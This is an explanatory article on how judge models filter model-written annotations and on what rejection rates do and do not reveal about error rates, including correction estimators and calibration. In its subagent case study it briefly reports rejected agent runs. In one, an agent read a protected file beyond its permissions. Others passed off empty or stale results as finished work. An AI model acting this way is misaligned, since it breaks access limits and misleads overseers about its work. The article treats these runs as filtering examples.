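# Rejection of model-generated annotations by a judge model: what the rejection rate measures and what filtering does to training data

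## Annotators, judges and what happens to a rejected annotation

An annotation is anything a model attaches to an input for later use in training or measurement, such as the label "spam" on an email, a score for an essay, a caption for a photograph, or the worked solution to an algebra problem. The model that writes the annotation is the annotator. A judge model is a language model that reads another model's annotations and accepts or rejects them. Developers use annotators because language models need a great many examples to learn from, and people take time and money to write them. They add a judge because annotators make mistakes that a model trained on their annotations may learn. The rejection rate is the share of annotations that the judge rejects.

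Annotator and judge are roles, and one model can fill both. Sometimes the two differ only in the instructions they receive. Some papers call the annotator a "generator", "teacher" or "labeler" and the judge a "verifier" or "validator".

The arrangement is older than language models. Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms, who paid workers small amounts to label data, mixed in questions whose answers they already knew. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) ranks this method among the most objective. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a workflow in which a separate review stage follows the creation stage. From 2023, researchers used language models as reviewers, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *From Generation to Judgment*, 2024).

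### One pipeline from start to finish

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) is a recent case with unusually full records. It concerns agents (language models that can run commands and open files) that hand part of a job to a second agent, the subagent. The main agent has to decide which files and tools the subagent may use. Models tend to grant too much access, and the researchers wanted training examples of agents that grant only what the job requires.

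The input to the pipeline is a Skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for a kind of work, such as scheduling social media posts. The language model GLM-5.2 reads the Skill, invents a realistic task around it, creates the files the task needs and writes a step-by-step procedure. In many tasks, the main agent is not allowed to access some of the files, so that it must delegate the steps that depend on them.

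Next, GLM-5.2, now acting as the annotator, receives the task and the procedure and carries out the task. The pipeline records every message, command and grant of permission. A smaller model will later learn to imitate this record, called a trajectory. The researchers remove the procedure before training because the trained model will have to work without one.

A separate session of GLM-5.2 then acts as judge. It receives the Skill's documentation, the task, the list of protected files, the permissions granted, the trajectory and the finished product, but not the procedure. Its prompt asks for a pass or a fail, with a one-sentence reason, on four criteria:

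- the product fulfills the core of the task with real data;
- the agent respected the limits on access;
- the trajectory reads like the work of a competent agent, with no mention of an external plan;
- the agent actually ran the Skill's code.

One fail is enough to reject the whole trajectory. In one rejected example, an outside service refused the agent's login, and the agent submitted a report in which every list of profiles and posts was empty. In another, the agent could not start a news crawler and based its report on an old results file in the workspace. A third agent printed two details from a protected settings file that only a subagent had permission to read. In the fourth example, the agent's product may have been usable, but the agent revealed the hidden procedure by writing that "step 7" of the task called for something.

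Of 4,413 trajectories, 2,871 passed all four criteria and 1,542 failed at least one, a rejection rate of about 35%. The judge recorded 895 failures for an incorrect or incomplete product, 431 for not genuinely running the Skill, 385 for an unnatural trajectory and 129 for a breach of access. These add up to 1,840, which is 298 more than the number of rejected trajectories, because one trajectory can fail several criteria. At least 1,244 trajectories therefore failed only one criterion, and at least 87 failed only for unnaturalness, having passed on the product, access and use of the Skill. A rejected annotation thus failed at least one criterion in the prompt, but was not necessarily wrong in the everyday sense.

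### After the verdict

The subagent study dropped its rejects, which is the simplest option. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual approach and also measures how the alternatives affect the yield, the share of annotations that survive the filter. Its annotators wrote questions and answers about contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. A judge checked whether the source passage supported each answer, and separately whether the answer was any good. With the largest of three annotators, dropping every reject left 4,649 of 8,039 items, or 58%. Allowing up to five fresh attempts per reject raised the yield to 72%. A repair procedure raised it to 88.5%. This procedure sent unsupported answers back to the annotator with a stricter prompt or a different randomness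 setting, and sent poor answers back with the judge's criticism.

The rejection rate was 42% on first attempts and 11.5% at the end of the process, with the same annotator and judge throughout. A published rejection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it is.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose an annotator always gets a certain problem wrong, and the judge catches 80% of wrong answers. A wrong answer then gets through 20% of the time with one attempt, and 74% of the time with up to six attempts if the judge's errors are independent. Real errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but harder problems still lead to more retries and therefore more chances for the judge to make a mistake.

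*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that also builds training data from Skills, repairs rejected tasks and retries rejected trajectories. It sends a rejected task to a repairing model with a list of the task's faults. It retries a rejected trajectory from scratch without feedback, so each trajectory it keeps is a single uninterrupted run. It drops anything that still fails at the attempt limit. The pipeline produced 27,164 trajectories from 32,000 combinations of task, annotator and software, a yield of 85% per combination rather than per attempt.

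Some judges correct the annotation themselves. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models label 1,881 utterances from online math tutoring, then had the same model or a different one keep or revise each label. Every utterance kept a label, and on average the labels moved closer to the human reference, though with some pairings of models they moved further from it. A mistaken rejection does more harm here than in a pipeline that drops rejected annotations, because it replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

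The last option is to send the rejected annotation to a person. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then sends the most suspicious labels to human reviewers, so the review budget determines how many labels count as suspicious. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharing video labeling between people and models at TikTok cut human labor by 27% to 85%, depending on the content type.

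### Verdicts, scores and preferences

The four-criterion judge returns a yes or a no, but many judges return a number, and somebody has to choose the cutoff. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Meta, where a model judge does a job that human auditors also do. In the paper's example, a reviewer grades an answer 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness, with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%. The total is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40, or 70%. The same answer passes if the researchers set the cutoff at 65% and goes back to be redone if they set it at 75%. AlpaGasus, a filter from 2023, also applied a cutoff to a model's scores.

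A developer can also decide in advance how many records to keep. In one comparison in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), GPT-4o scores records of programming work from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and the 1,024 records with the highest averages form the training set. A larger pool would have raised the rejection rate even if the work were of the same quality.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two annotations for one input and picks the better. Half of all annotations lose regardless of quality, unless the judge can declare a tie, and a bad annotation can win against a worse one. The order in which the annotations are shown can also affect the verdict. Li and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to ask the judge again with the order reversed and record a tie if the answers conflict. The rejection rate makes most sense as a measure of annotators when the judge gives yes/no verdicts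 or scores with a cutoff fixed in advance.

### Checks from outside the models

The subagent researchers checked how much the verdicts depended on the choice of judge by giving 100 random trajectories from the unfiltered set to a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the same inputs and criteria. The two judges agreed on 91% of the overall decisions. This figure does not measure accuracy, because the judges could agree and both be wrong, and the comparison included no human verdict or test that could show which was right when they differed.

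Unlike a judge model, an answer key or a unit test provides a known correct result to compare against. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a given input and checks whether it produces the expected result. Many pipelines use a check of this kind first and a judge second. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a project on agents that search the web, collected five attempts at each question, discarded those whose final answer disagreed with the known one, and only then had a judge examine the reasoning and tool use. The two methods can overlap. In *OpenSearch-VL*, a model decided whether an answer's wording matched the key, and the judge in *Interlock* (2026) inspects files and writes its own checking scripts before giving a verdict.

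Tests are not always independent of the models either. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that in common pipelines a model writes both the unit tests and the solutions. A solution must usually pass every test, so one test with a wrong expected result is enough to reject correct code. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write checking programs for 222 tasks and tested the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. Most of the mistaken rejections they analyzed came from programs that accepted none of the tested solutions to their task.

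Comparing a judge's decisions with those of people or with trusted tests comes closer to measuring its accuracy. In *ToolLoop* (2026) the judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 100 items, and in *Probe to Act* (2026) a judge of web-browsing agents agreed with functional tests 83% of the time. But a single percentage combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong items and rejecting correct ones. If 6% of a batch were wrong, a judge that accepted everything would also score 94%.

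### The four outcomes

Telling the two kinds of mistake apart requires a reference standard, usually careful human review, to classify each annotation as sound or wrong. Combining that classification with the judge's verdict gives four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented for a batch of 1,000 annotations.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound annotation | 720 (rightly kept) | 80 (false rejections) | 800 |
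| Wrong annotation | 40 (missed errors) | 160 (detected errors) | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The error rate, the share of all annotations that are wrong, is 20%, and the rejection rate is 24%. Four more rates follow from the table:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong annotations that the judge rejects: 160 / 200 = 80%.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of sound annotations that the judge rejects: 80 / 800 = 10%.
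- The yield is the share of all annotations that the judge accepts: 760 / 1,000 = 76%.
- The residual error rate is the share of accepted annotations that are still wrong: 40 / 760, or about 5.3%.

Readers often confuse these rates because their denominators differ. The judge misses 20% of the errors, but only about 5% of the annotations it accepts are wrong, because most of the batch was sound. It rejects one in ten sound annotations, and these make up a third of all its rejections. Papers that treat acceptance as the positive result call the detection rate "specificity" or the "true negative rate", and their false-rejection rate is one minus "sensitivity".

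For the subagent study, only the totals of such a table exist, 2,871 accepted and 1,542 rejected. Estimating how many of the rejected annotations were sound and how many of the accepted ones were wrong would require a calibration set, a sample judged by both people and the judge model. The 100 trajectories sent to GPT-6 Sol cannot serve as one because no person judged them.

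## What a rejection rate says about the error rate

Suppose a judge rejects 1,200 of 10,000 annotations, a rejection rate of 12%. The true error rate could be 9%, 38% or zero, depending on the judge's detection rate and false-rejection rate.

### One equation, three unknowns

A judge's rejections consist of wrong annotations that it detected and sound annotations that it rejected by mistake. As shares of the whole batch, these add up as follows:

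rejection rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-rejection rate

For the batch of 1,000 annotations in the previous section, the rejection rate is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24. The next table applies the equation to three imaginary judges that each reject 1,200 of 10,000 annotations.

| | Strong judge | Weak judge | Overstrict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 25% | any |
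| False-rejection rate | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong annotations in the batch | 930 (9.3%) | 3,810 (38.1%) | 0 |
| Wrong annotations rejected | 837 | 952 | 0 |
| Sound annotations rejected | 363 | 248 | 1,200 |
| Wrong annotations accepted | 93 | 2,858 | 0 |

About 1% of the annotations the strong judge accepted are wrong, compared with 32% of those the weak judge accepted. The overstrict judge rejected 1,200 good annotations from a batch with no errors. Checking rejected annotations by hand would identify the overstrict judge, but it would hardly distinguish the strong judge from the weak one, since 70% of the strong judge's rejections and 79% of the weak judge's are justified. Telling those two apart also requires checking accepted annotations.

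The equation has three unknowns and the developer observes only the rejection rate, so two of the unknowns must come from another source. Knowing that the judge never makes one kind of mistake is enough to bound the error rate. If the judge rejects 12% of the batch and never rejects a sound annotation, at least 12% of the batch is wrong. If it detects every error, at most 12% is wrong. If it makes both kinds of mistake, the error rate could be above or below 12%.

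The rejection rate equals the error rate only when the judge accepts as many wrong annotations as it rejects correct ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) studied models that recommend products and films. It used a judge to decide whether each recommended title existed in a catalog, and compared the judge's decisions with 201 human ones. The judge accepted 8 titles that were not in the catalog and rejected 16 that were. It was therefore wrong about 12% of the titles, but because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, its rejection rate was only 4 percentage points higher than the share of titles missing from the catalog. That may be accurate enough for estimating a rate, but a training set filtered by this judge would keep the 8 bad items and lose the 16 good ones.

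A judge's rejection rate overstates the error rate of good annotators and understates that of bad ones. The two rates are equal when the error rate is f / (f + 1 − d), where d is the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the judge detects 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so the rates are equal at 25%. For the weak judge above, they are equal at 5%, so the rejection rate will understate the error rate of nearly any batch with a serious problem.

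Differences between batches also look smaller in the rejection rate than in the error rate. If an annotator's error rate falls by 10 points, the strong judge's rejection rate falls by 8.6 points and the weak judge's by only 2.1. A change to the weak judge's prompt that raised its false-rejection rate from 4% to 7% would hide the improvement completely.

### Solving for the error rate

If both of the judge's rates are known, the equation can be solved for the error rate:

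error rate = (rejection rate − f) / (d − f)

The formula gives an error rate of (12 − 4) / (90 − 4), or 9.3%, for the strong judge and (12 − 4) / (25 − 4), or 38.1%, for the weak one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues recommend using it for judge models and estimating both rates from a calibration set.

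If a judge rejects wrong and sound annotations equally often, the rejection rate is the same whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, exclude this case because the verdicts then carry no information. If the judge rejects wrong annotations only slightly more often than sound ones, the formula gives an estimate, but a small error in the detection rate changes it a lot. With a detection rate of 14% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, the 1,200 rejections give an estimated error rate of 50%. If the detection rate is really 15%, the estimate drops to 40%, and if it is 13%, it rises to 67%. A calibration set of ordinary size cannot measure a detection rate to within one point.

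The formula can also return impossible values. The true rejection rate is a weighted average of the false-rejection rate and the detection rate, so it always lies between them. When these rates are estimated from small samples, the observed rejection rate can fall outside that range. For example, if the false-rejection rate estimated from the calibration set is 13% and the judge rejects 12% of a batch, the estimated error rate is negative.

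This happened to Ravikumar, whose calibration set for the film catalog contained only three titles that were not in the catalog. Three of the four corrected rates came out negative, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to set negative corrected rates to zero. The model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but zero then means "too few to measure" rather than "none". The average of many such estimates is also too high, because negative estimates are raised to zero while overestimates are left unchanged.

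In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rate and both of the judge's rates together, restricting the judge's rates to a range that is plausible given the calibration set. This makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias. Their method reduced mean squared error by at most about 9% relative to comparable methods. When they also grouped items by the judge's confidence, the reduction was at most about 30% relative to the strongest method. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce.

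Correcting the rejection rate cannot recover the error rate if the judge rejects nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects in them. With no rejections, the estimator gives at most zero, whatever rates one puts in. Part of the cause was that the developers had connected the pass/fail result to crashes and a few fixed tests, and not to the judge's quality scores.

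Zhang and colleagues calculated that a flag rate of 10% would imply a true defect rate between 29% and 56%, given a detection rate of 18% to 22% and a false-rejection rate of 0% to 5%. The range is only an illustration, because they assumed the false-rejection rates and based the detection rates on recurring patterns of defects rather than single conversations.

### How uncertain the estimate is

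With 10,000 annotations, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around a 12% rejection rate runs from 11.4% to 12.6%. It estimates how often this judge rejects annotations of this kind. It is badly wrong as an interval for the error rate, and judging another million annotations would only narrow it around the wrong number. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value except at a few particular error rates.

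An honest interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. Write r for the rejection rate, e for the error rate and n for the number of judged annotations, and let the calibration set contain w wrong and s sound annotations. In these terms, the formula that Lee and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected estimate is:

variance ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + e² × d(1 − d)/w + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/s ] / (d − f)²

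The first term inside the brackets is the sampling error of the rejection rate, which is negligible when the judge checks thousands of annotations. The second term comes from uncertainty in the detection rate and the third from uncertainty in the false-rejection rate. Only more human labels shrink these two. Dividing by (d − f)² then multiplies the variance by 1.4 for the strong judge and by 23 for the weak judge.

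With a calibration set of 200 annotations drawn at random from the same source as the batch, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 9.3% plus or minus 3.4 points for the strong judge. For the weak judge it is 38.1% plus or minus 20.6 points, so the error rate could be 18% or 58%.

Lee and colleagues found that an interval shorter than 0.1 (10 percentage points) needs about 200 calibration examples in one setting, where the judge detects 70% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones and accepts 30% of all answers. This setting is favorable because the estimated accuracy is exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted half of the answers, the variance formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide with 200 examples, and shortening it to 0.1 would take nearly 900.

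The mix of wrong and sound calibration examples also affects the width of the interval. For the strong judge, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-rejection rate, because most of the batch is sound. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten wrong and ten sound examples, then calculating how to divide the rest. For the strong judge, this gives about 36 wrong and 164 sound examples and an interval of plus or minus 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 for an even split. Nobody knows which annotations are wrong before people label them, so this method works best with an existing pool of labeled examples.

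Sometimes the question is only whether the error rate is below some limit. Feng and colleagues turn the limit into a threshold for the rejection rate, then lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 15%, an error rate at which the strong judge would reject 16.9% of annotations. With the calibration set of 200 and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad batch, the rejection rate has to be below about 14.2%, so the batch with a 12% rejection rate passes. If the judge's two rates were known exactly, any batch with a rejection rate below 16.3% would pass. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for this kind of loss, which comes from having to estimate how good the judge is.

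### Correcting the judge's average instead

If people have to label 200 annotations anyway, they could count the errors among them and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimator is more precise than this direct count. If a judge is equally accurate on wrong and sound annotations, it must be right at least 85% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, the estimator is more precise only if the error rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

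Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels to correct the judge's rejection rate directly, without estimating the detection rate or the false-rejection rate. It measures the difference between the judge's rejection rate and the error rate people find in the labeled sample, then subtracts that difference from the rejection rate for the full batch. Suppose the judge rejects 12% of the batch and 28 of 200 sampled annotations (14%), and people find that 21 of the 200 are wrong (10.5%). The judge overcounts by 3.5 points in the sample, so the estimated error rate for the batch is 12% − 3.5%, or 8.5%. This is lower than the sample's 10.5% because the judge rejected a larger share of the sample than of the batch, which suggests that the sample contained a larger share of bad annotations.

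A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets. With a useless judge the weight drops to zero and only the human labels remain. The published variance formulas give the following 95% margins for the running example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels in addition to the 10,000 judged annotations:

| Method | Strong judge (error rate 9.3%) | Weak judge (error rate 38.1%) |
|---|---|---|
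| Human labels alone | ± 4.0 points | ± 6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 3.4 points | ± 20.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.0 points | ± 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ± 2.6 points | ± 6.4 points |

With the weak judge, Rogan–Gladen is three times worse than ignoring the judge's verdicts. PPI++ does slightly better than ignoring them, but hardly enough to justify running the judge for this purpose.

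The ordering of the two corrections in the example holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the labeled annotations are a random sample and the judge is imperfect, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly uninformative for a quantity between 0 and 1.

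For yes/no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a simple weighted average. It combines the share of wrong annotations among the labeled rejections with the share among the labeled acceptances, weighted by how often the judge rejects and accepts in the full batch. For the weak judge, this is 12% × 0.79 + 88% × 0.325, which again gives 38.1%.

### When the calibration data come from elsewhere

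The last comparison assumed that the calibration set was a random sample from the batch. But calibration sets are often older than the batch, or deliberately filled with errors to test the judge. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is then the safer choice, because it only needs the detection rate and the false-rejection rate to match between the calibration set and the batch, while prediction-powered inference also needs the share of wrong annotations to match.

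The two methods give different estimates for the weak judge, which rejects 12% of all annotations. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 wrong and 100 sound annotations, and the judge rejects 25 of the wrong ones and 4 of the sound ones. Rogan–Gladen uses these rates, 25% and 4%, and gives the correct error rate of 38.1%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 14.5% of the calibration set that the judge rejects from the 50% that is wrong, adds the difference of 35.5 points to 12%, and gives 47.5%. In simulations with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%, Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

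But the simulations assumed that the judge's two rates stay fixed, which is doubtful for real data. If the errors in the new batch are subtler than those in the calibration set, the detection rate falls and Rogan–Gladen is biased too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and name length, style and type of prompt as things that could change a judge's behavior. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists the assumption of constant rates across all 65,704 pairs as a limitation.

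Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a judge's scores on one model's answers and tested whether the calibration held for other models answering prompts from the same set. It held for a near copy of the model, a more expensive model and one with a different instruction prompt. But for a model told to be unhelpful, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average. The reference standard was GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the calibrated scores match human judgment. They propose labeling a small sample in every new setting and checking whether the average error is still about zero.

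The disagreement matters less for filtering training data than for many other uses of judges, because the developer has the whole batch and can label a random sample of it. PPI++ is then the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where new labels are unavailable and there is good reason to believe that the judge behaves as it did before.

### One calibration for several annotators

A developer who wants to choose between annotators may be tempted to calibrate the judge on one of them and use the result for all. With Rogan–Gladen, the false-rejection rate in the numerator then cancels out, and the estimated difference between two annotators is simply:

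difference in error rate = difference in rejection rate / (d − f)

A shared calibration therefore cannot change the order of the annotators, as long as the judge is better than chance. It widens the gap between their raw rejection rates, so if the raw rates put two annotators in the wrong order, the corrected rates keep that order with a larger gap.

Suppose the running example has a second annotator. The judge rejects 16% of its annotations, detects 90% of its errors and falsely rejects 4% of its correct annotations, so its error rate is 14%. The judge rejects 12% of the first annotator's work, with the same false-rejection rate, but the first annotator makes errors of a kind the judge detects only 25% of the time, so its true error rate is 38.1%. If the developer calibrates on the second annotator alone, and so assumes 90% detection for both, the first annotator's error rate appears to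 be 9.3%, lower than the second's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, though it came mostly from false rejections. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 was more accurate (76.6% correct against 71.8%), but the judge rejected 25% of its correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

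Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with a calibration taken from Qwen put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, with Gemma 3 an estimated 21.8 points behind.

Fiedler derives the size of the bias. In terms of the error rate of annotator A, when the judge's rates come from annotator B, it is:

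bias = [ e_A × (d_A − d_B) + (1 − e_A) × (f_A − f_B) ] / (d_B − f_B)

For Gemma 3, most of the error in the estimate comes from the difference in false-rejection rates. The numerator is about 0.17 and the denominator 0.38, so the formula overstates the model's error rate by about 46 points. Sampling error in the calibration set accounts for the rest of the gap between the model's true accuracy, 77%, and the estimate, 24%.

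Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if it shares calibration data. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use one model's labels for another turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with the same division by d − f. Labeling a sample from each annotator is better, but the comparison can still fail. On the biology questions with Mistral Large, Rogan–Gladen with separate calibrations gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference of 4.8 points.

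Comparing d − f for each annotator first, as Fiedler recommends, can fail to show that the judge treats them differently. The comparison gave clear warning on the biology questions but not on the mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in d − f included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. When annotators are close, a small difference in how the judge treats them is enough to make one look better than the other.

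### What to report beside a rejection rate

Fiedler's checklist for judge-based evaluations carries over to filters with few changes. A reader needs to know:

- how many annotations the judge read and rejected, and whether the count covers first attempts or the end of a process with retries;
- which judge, prompt and cutoff produced the verdicts;
- how the developers chose the calibration set, and which annotator's work it contains;
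- how many calibration annotations were wrong and how many were sound, and how many of each the judge rejected;
- the estimated error rate, with the method behind it and an interval that includes the uncertainty of the calibration;
- for a comparison of annotators, the judge's rates for each of them separately.

It also helps to know who supplied the human labels and how often they agreed. Two people independently labeled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If the judge catches an error that the human reviewer missed, its rejection counts as false in the calibration set.

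A report can include much of this in a few sentences. For the strong judge, it might state that the judge rejected 1,200 of 10,000 first attempts. It might add that people checked a random sample of 200 from the same source and found 19 wrong annotations, 17 of which the judge had rejected, and 181 sound ones, 7 of which it had rejected. From these counts, a reader can use PPI++ to estimate an error rate of 9.5%, give or take about 2.6 points. The detection rate, 17 out of 19, is much less certain and could be from about 69% to 97%.

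## How often judges detect wrong annotations

The previous section used two hypothetical judges, a strong one that detects 90% of wrong annotations and a weak one that detects 25%. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured 14 real judges in *Beyond Consensus*, and most of them detected no more than 25%.

### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote comments on particular lines of each program, and the same 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. People also labeled every comment written by six of the models as valid or invalid. These six wrote 5,973 comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Of the invalid comments, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

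Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the annotator's corrected version, the test results and the comments. The prompt contained a worked example and instructions to look for the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and then call each comment valid or invalid with a short justification.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, fewer than any other judge. Judges that ranked high on Chatbot Arena did not always have a good detection rate.

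Some of Gemini's false rejections may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the human labels. Gemini had to judge whether each comment accurately addressed the student's mistake. The human labelers also accepted comments that suggested a general improvement to the code or merely explained it, and these made up 900 of the 5,520 valid comments (16%). A judge that followed the prompt exactly would have rejected these 900, which is about as many valid comments as Gemini rejected. The paper does not break the rejections down by type, so the similar totals could be a coincidence.

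### Panels of judges

Majority voting, a common remedy for unreliable judges, fails when most of them miss the same errors. A majority vote of all 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter got past every judge. If the judges had missed errors independently, all 14 would have missed a given error about 10% of the time if each caught 15% of errors, and about 2% of the time if each caught 25%.

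Jain and colleagues therefore lowered the number of votes needed for a rejection to four of the 14 judges, a rule they call the "minority veto". This raised the detection rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. Requiring only one vote would catch nearly three quarters of the invalid comments. But all 14 judges agreed on only 58% of the valid ones, so that rule could reject as many as 42% of them.

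The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, for example because the judge misquoted the comment or broke the output format. A comment needed eight acceptances to pass the majority vote, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. Across the six annotators, the majority vote's largest error in estimating the share of valid comments was 14.8 percentage points. This fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts. The veto counts only actual rejections, and its largest error was 2.8 points. This comparison somewhat favors the veto, because the researchers chose its threshold of four using the human labels. The veto's largest error was 4.4 points on annotators held out for testing.

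Individual judges' estimates of the share of valid comments were off by up to 17.6 percentage points. The judges were lenient overall, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge put the share of valid comments by Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, when the true figure was 92.8%.

The most accurate estimates came from a regression that applies the previous section's equation, rewritten for acceptance rates, to every pairing of annotator and judge. With 14 annotators and 14 judges, there are 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns (one error rate per annotator and two rates per judge). Without any human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, because the fit tends to treat annotations as valid when lenient judges accept them. To correct this, the regression adds a penalty for departing from what the human labels showed, and gives detection rates ten times the weight of acceptance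 rates for valid comments. Labels for one annotator were enough to match the best panel. With labels for five, the maximum error fell to 1.2 points. This figure is an average over six tests, because using five of the six labeled annotators left only one to test on each time.

The regression assumes that a judge treats all annotators alike, which was not the case on Fiedler's biology questions. It also doesn't help in choosing which comments to drop, because it corrects the estimated share of errors without changing individual verdicts.

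The study covers a single task, and its newest judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, date from 2025 and have since been superseded. Its detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current judge will do on other material, but they still realistically show what a filter does when its judge misses most errors.

### When most rejections are mistakes

If a batch of 1,000 annotations contains 75 errors, and a judge detects 25% of the errors and rejects 4% of the sound annotations, the judge rejects about 19 wrong annotations and 37 sound ones. Only a third of the rejected annotations are wrong, and 56 of the 75 errors remain in the batch. But the rejection rate is 5.6%, fairly close to the true error rate of 7.5%, so a developer who knew both rates might mistakenly think that the judge was finding most of the errors.

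The share of rejections that are justified is called their precision. With e for the error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-rejection rate, it is:

precision = e × d / [ e × d + (1 − e) × f ]

This judge's precision is 11% if 2% of the annotations are wrong, 34% if 7.5% are wrong and 61% if 20% are wrong. The weak judge in the previous section has the same detection and false-rejection rates, but 38% of the annotations in its batch were wrong, so 79% of its rejections were justified. If a developer switches to a better annotator and keeps the same judge, a larger share of the rejections will be mistakes.

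A judge can have high overall accuracy even if it detects few wrong annotations. The next table applies the rates that Jain and colleagues measured to a batch with 7.5% errors, and adds a baseline that accepts every annotation.

| | Accepts everything | Typical judge | Four-vote veto | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0% | 25% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| False-rejection rate | 0% | 4% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
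| Rejection rate | 0% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Precision of rejections | – | 34% | 36% | 21% |
| Residual error rate | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
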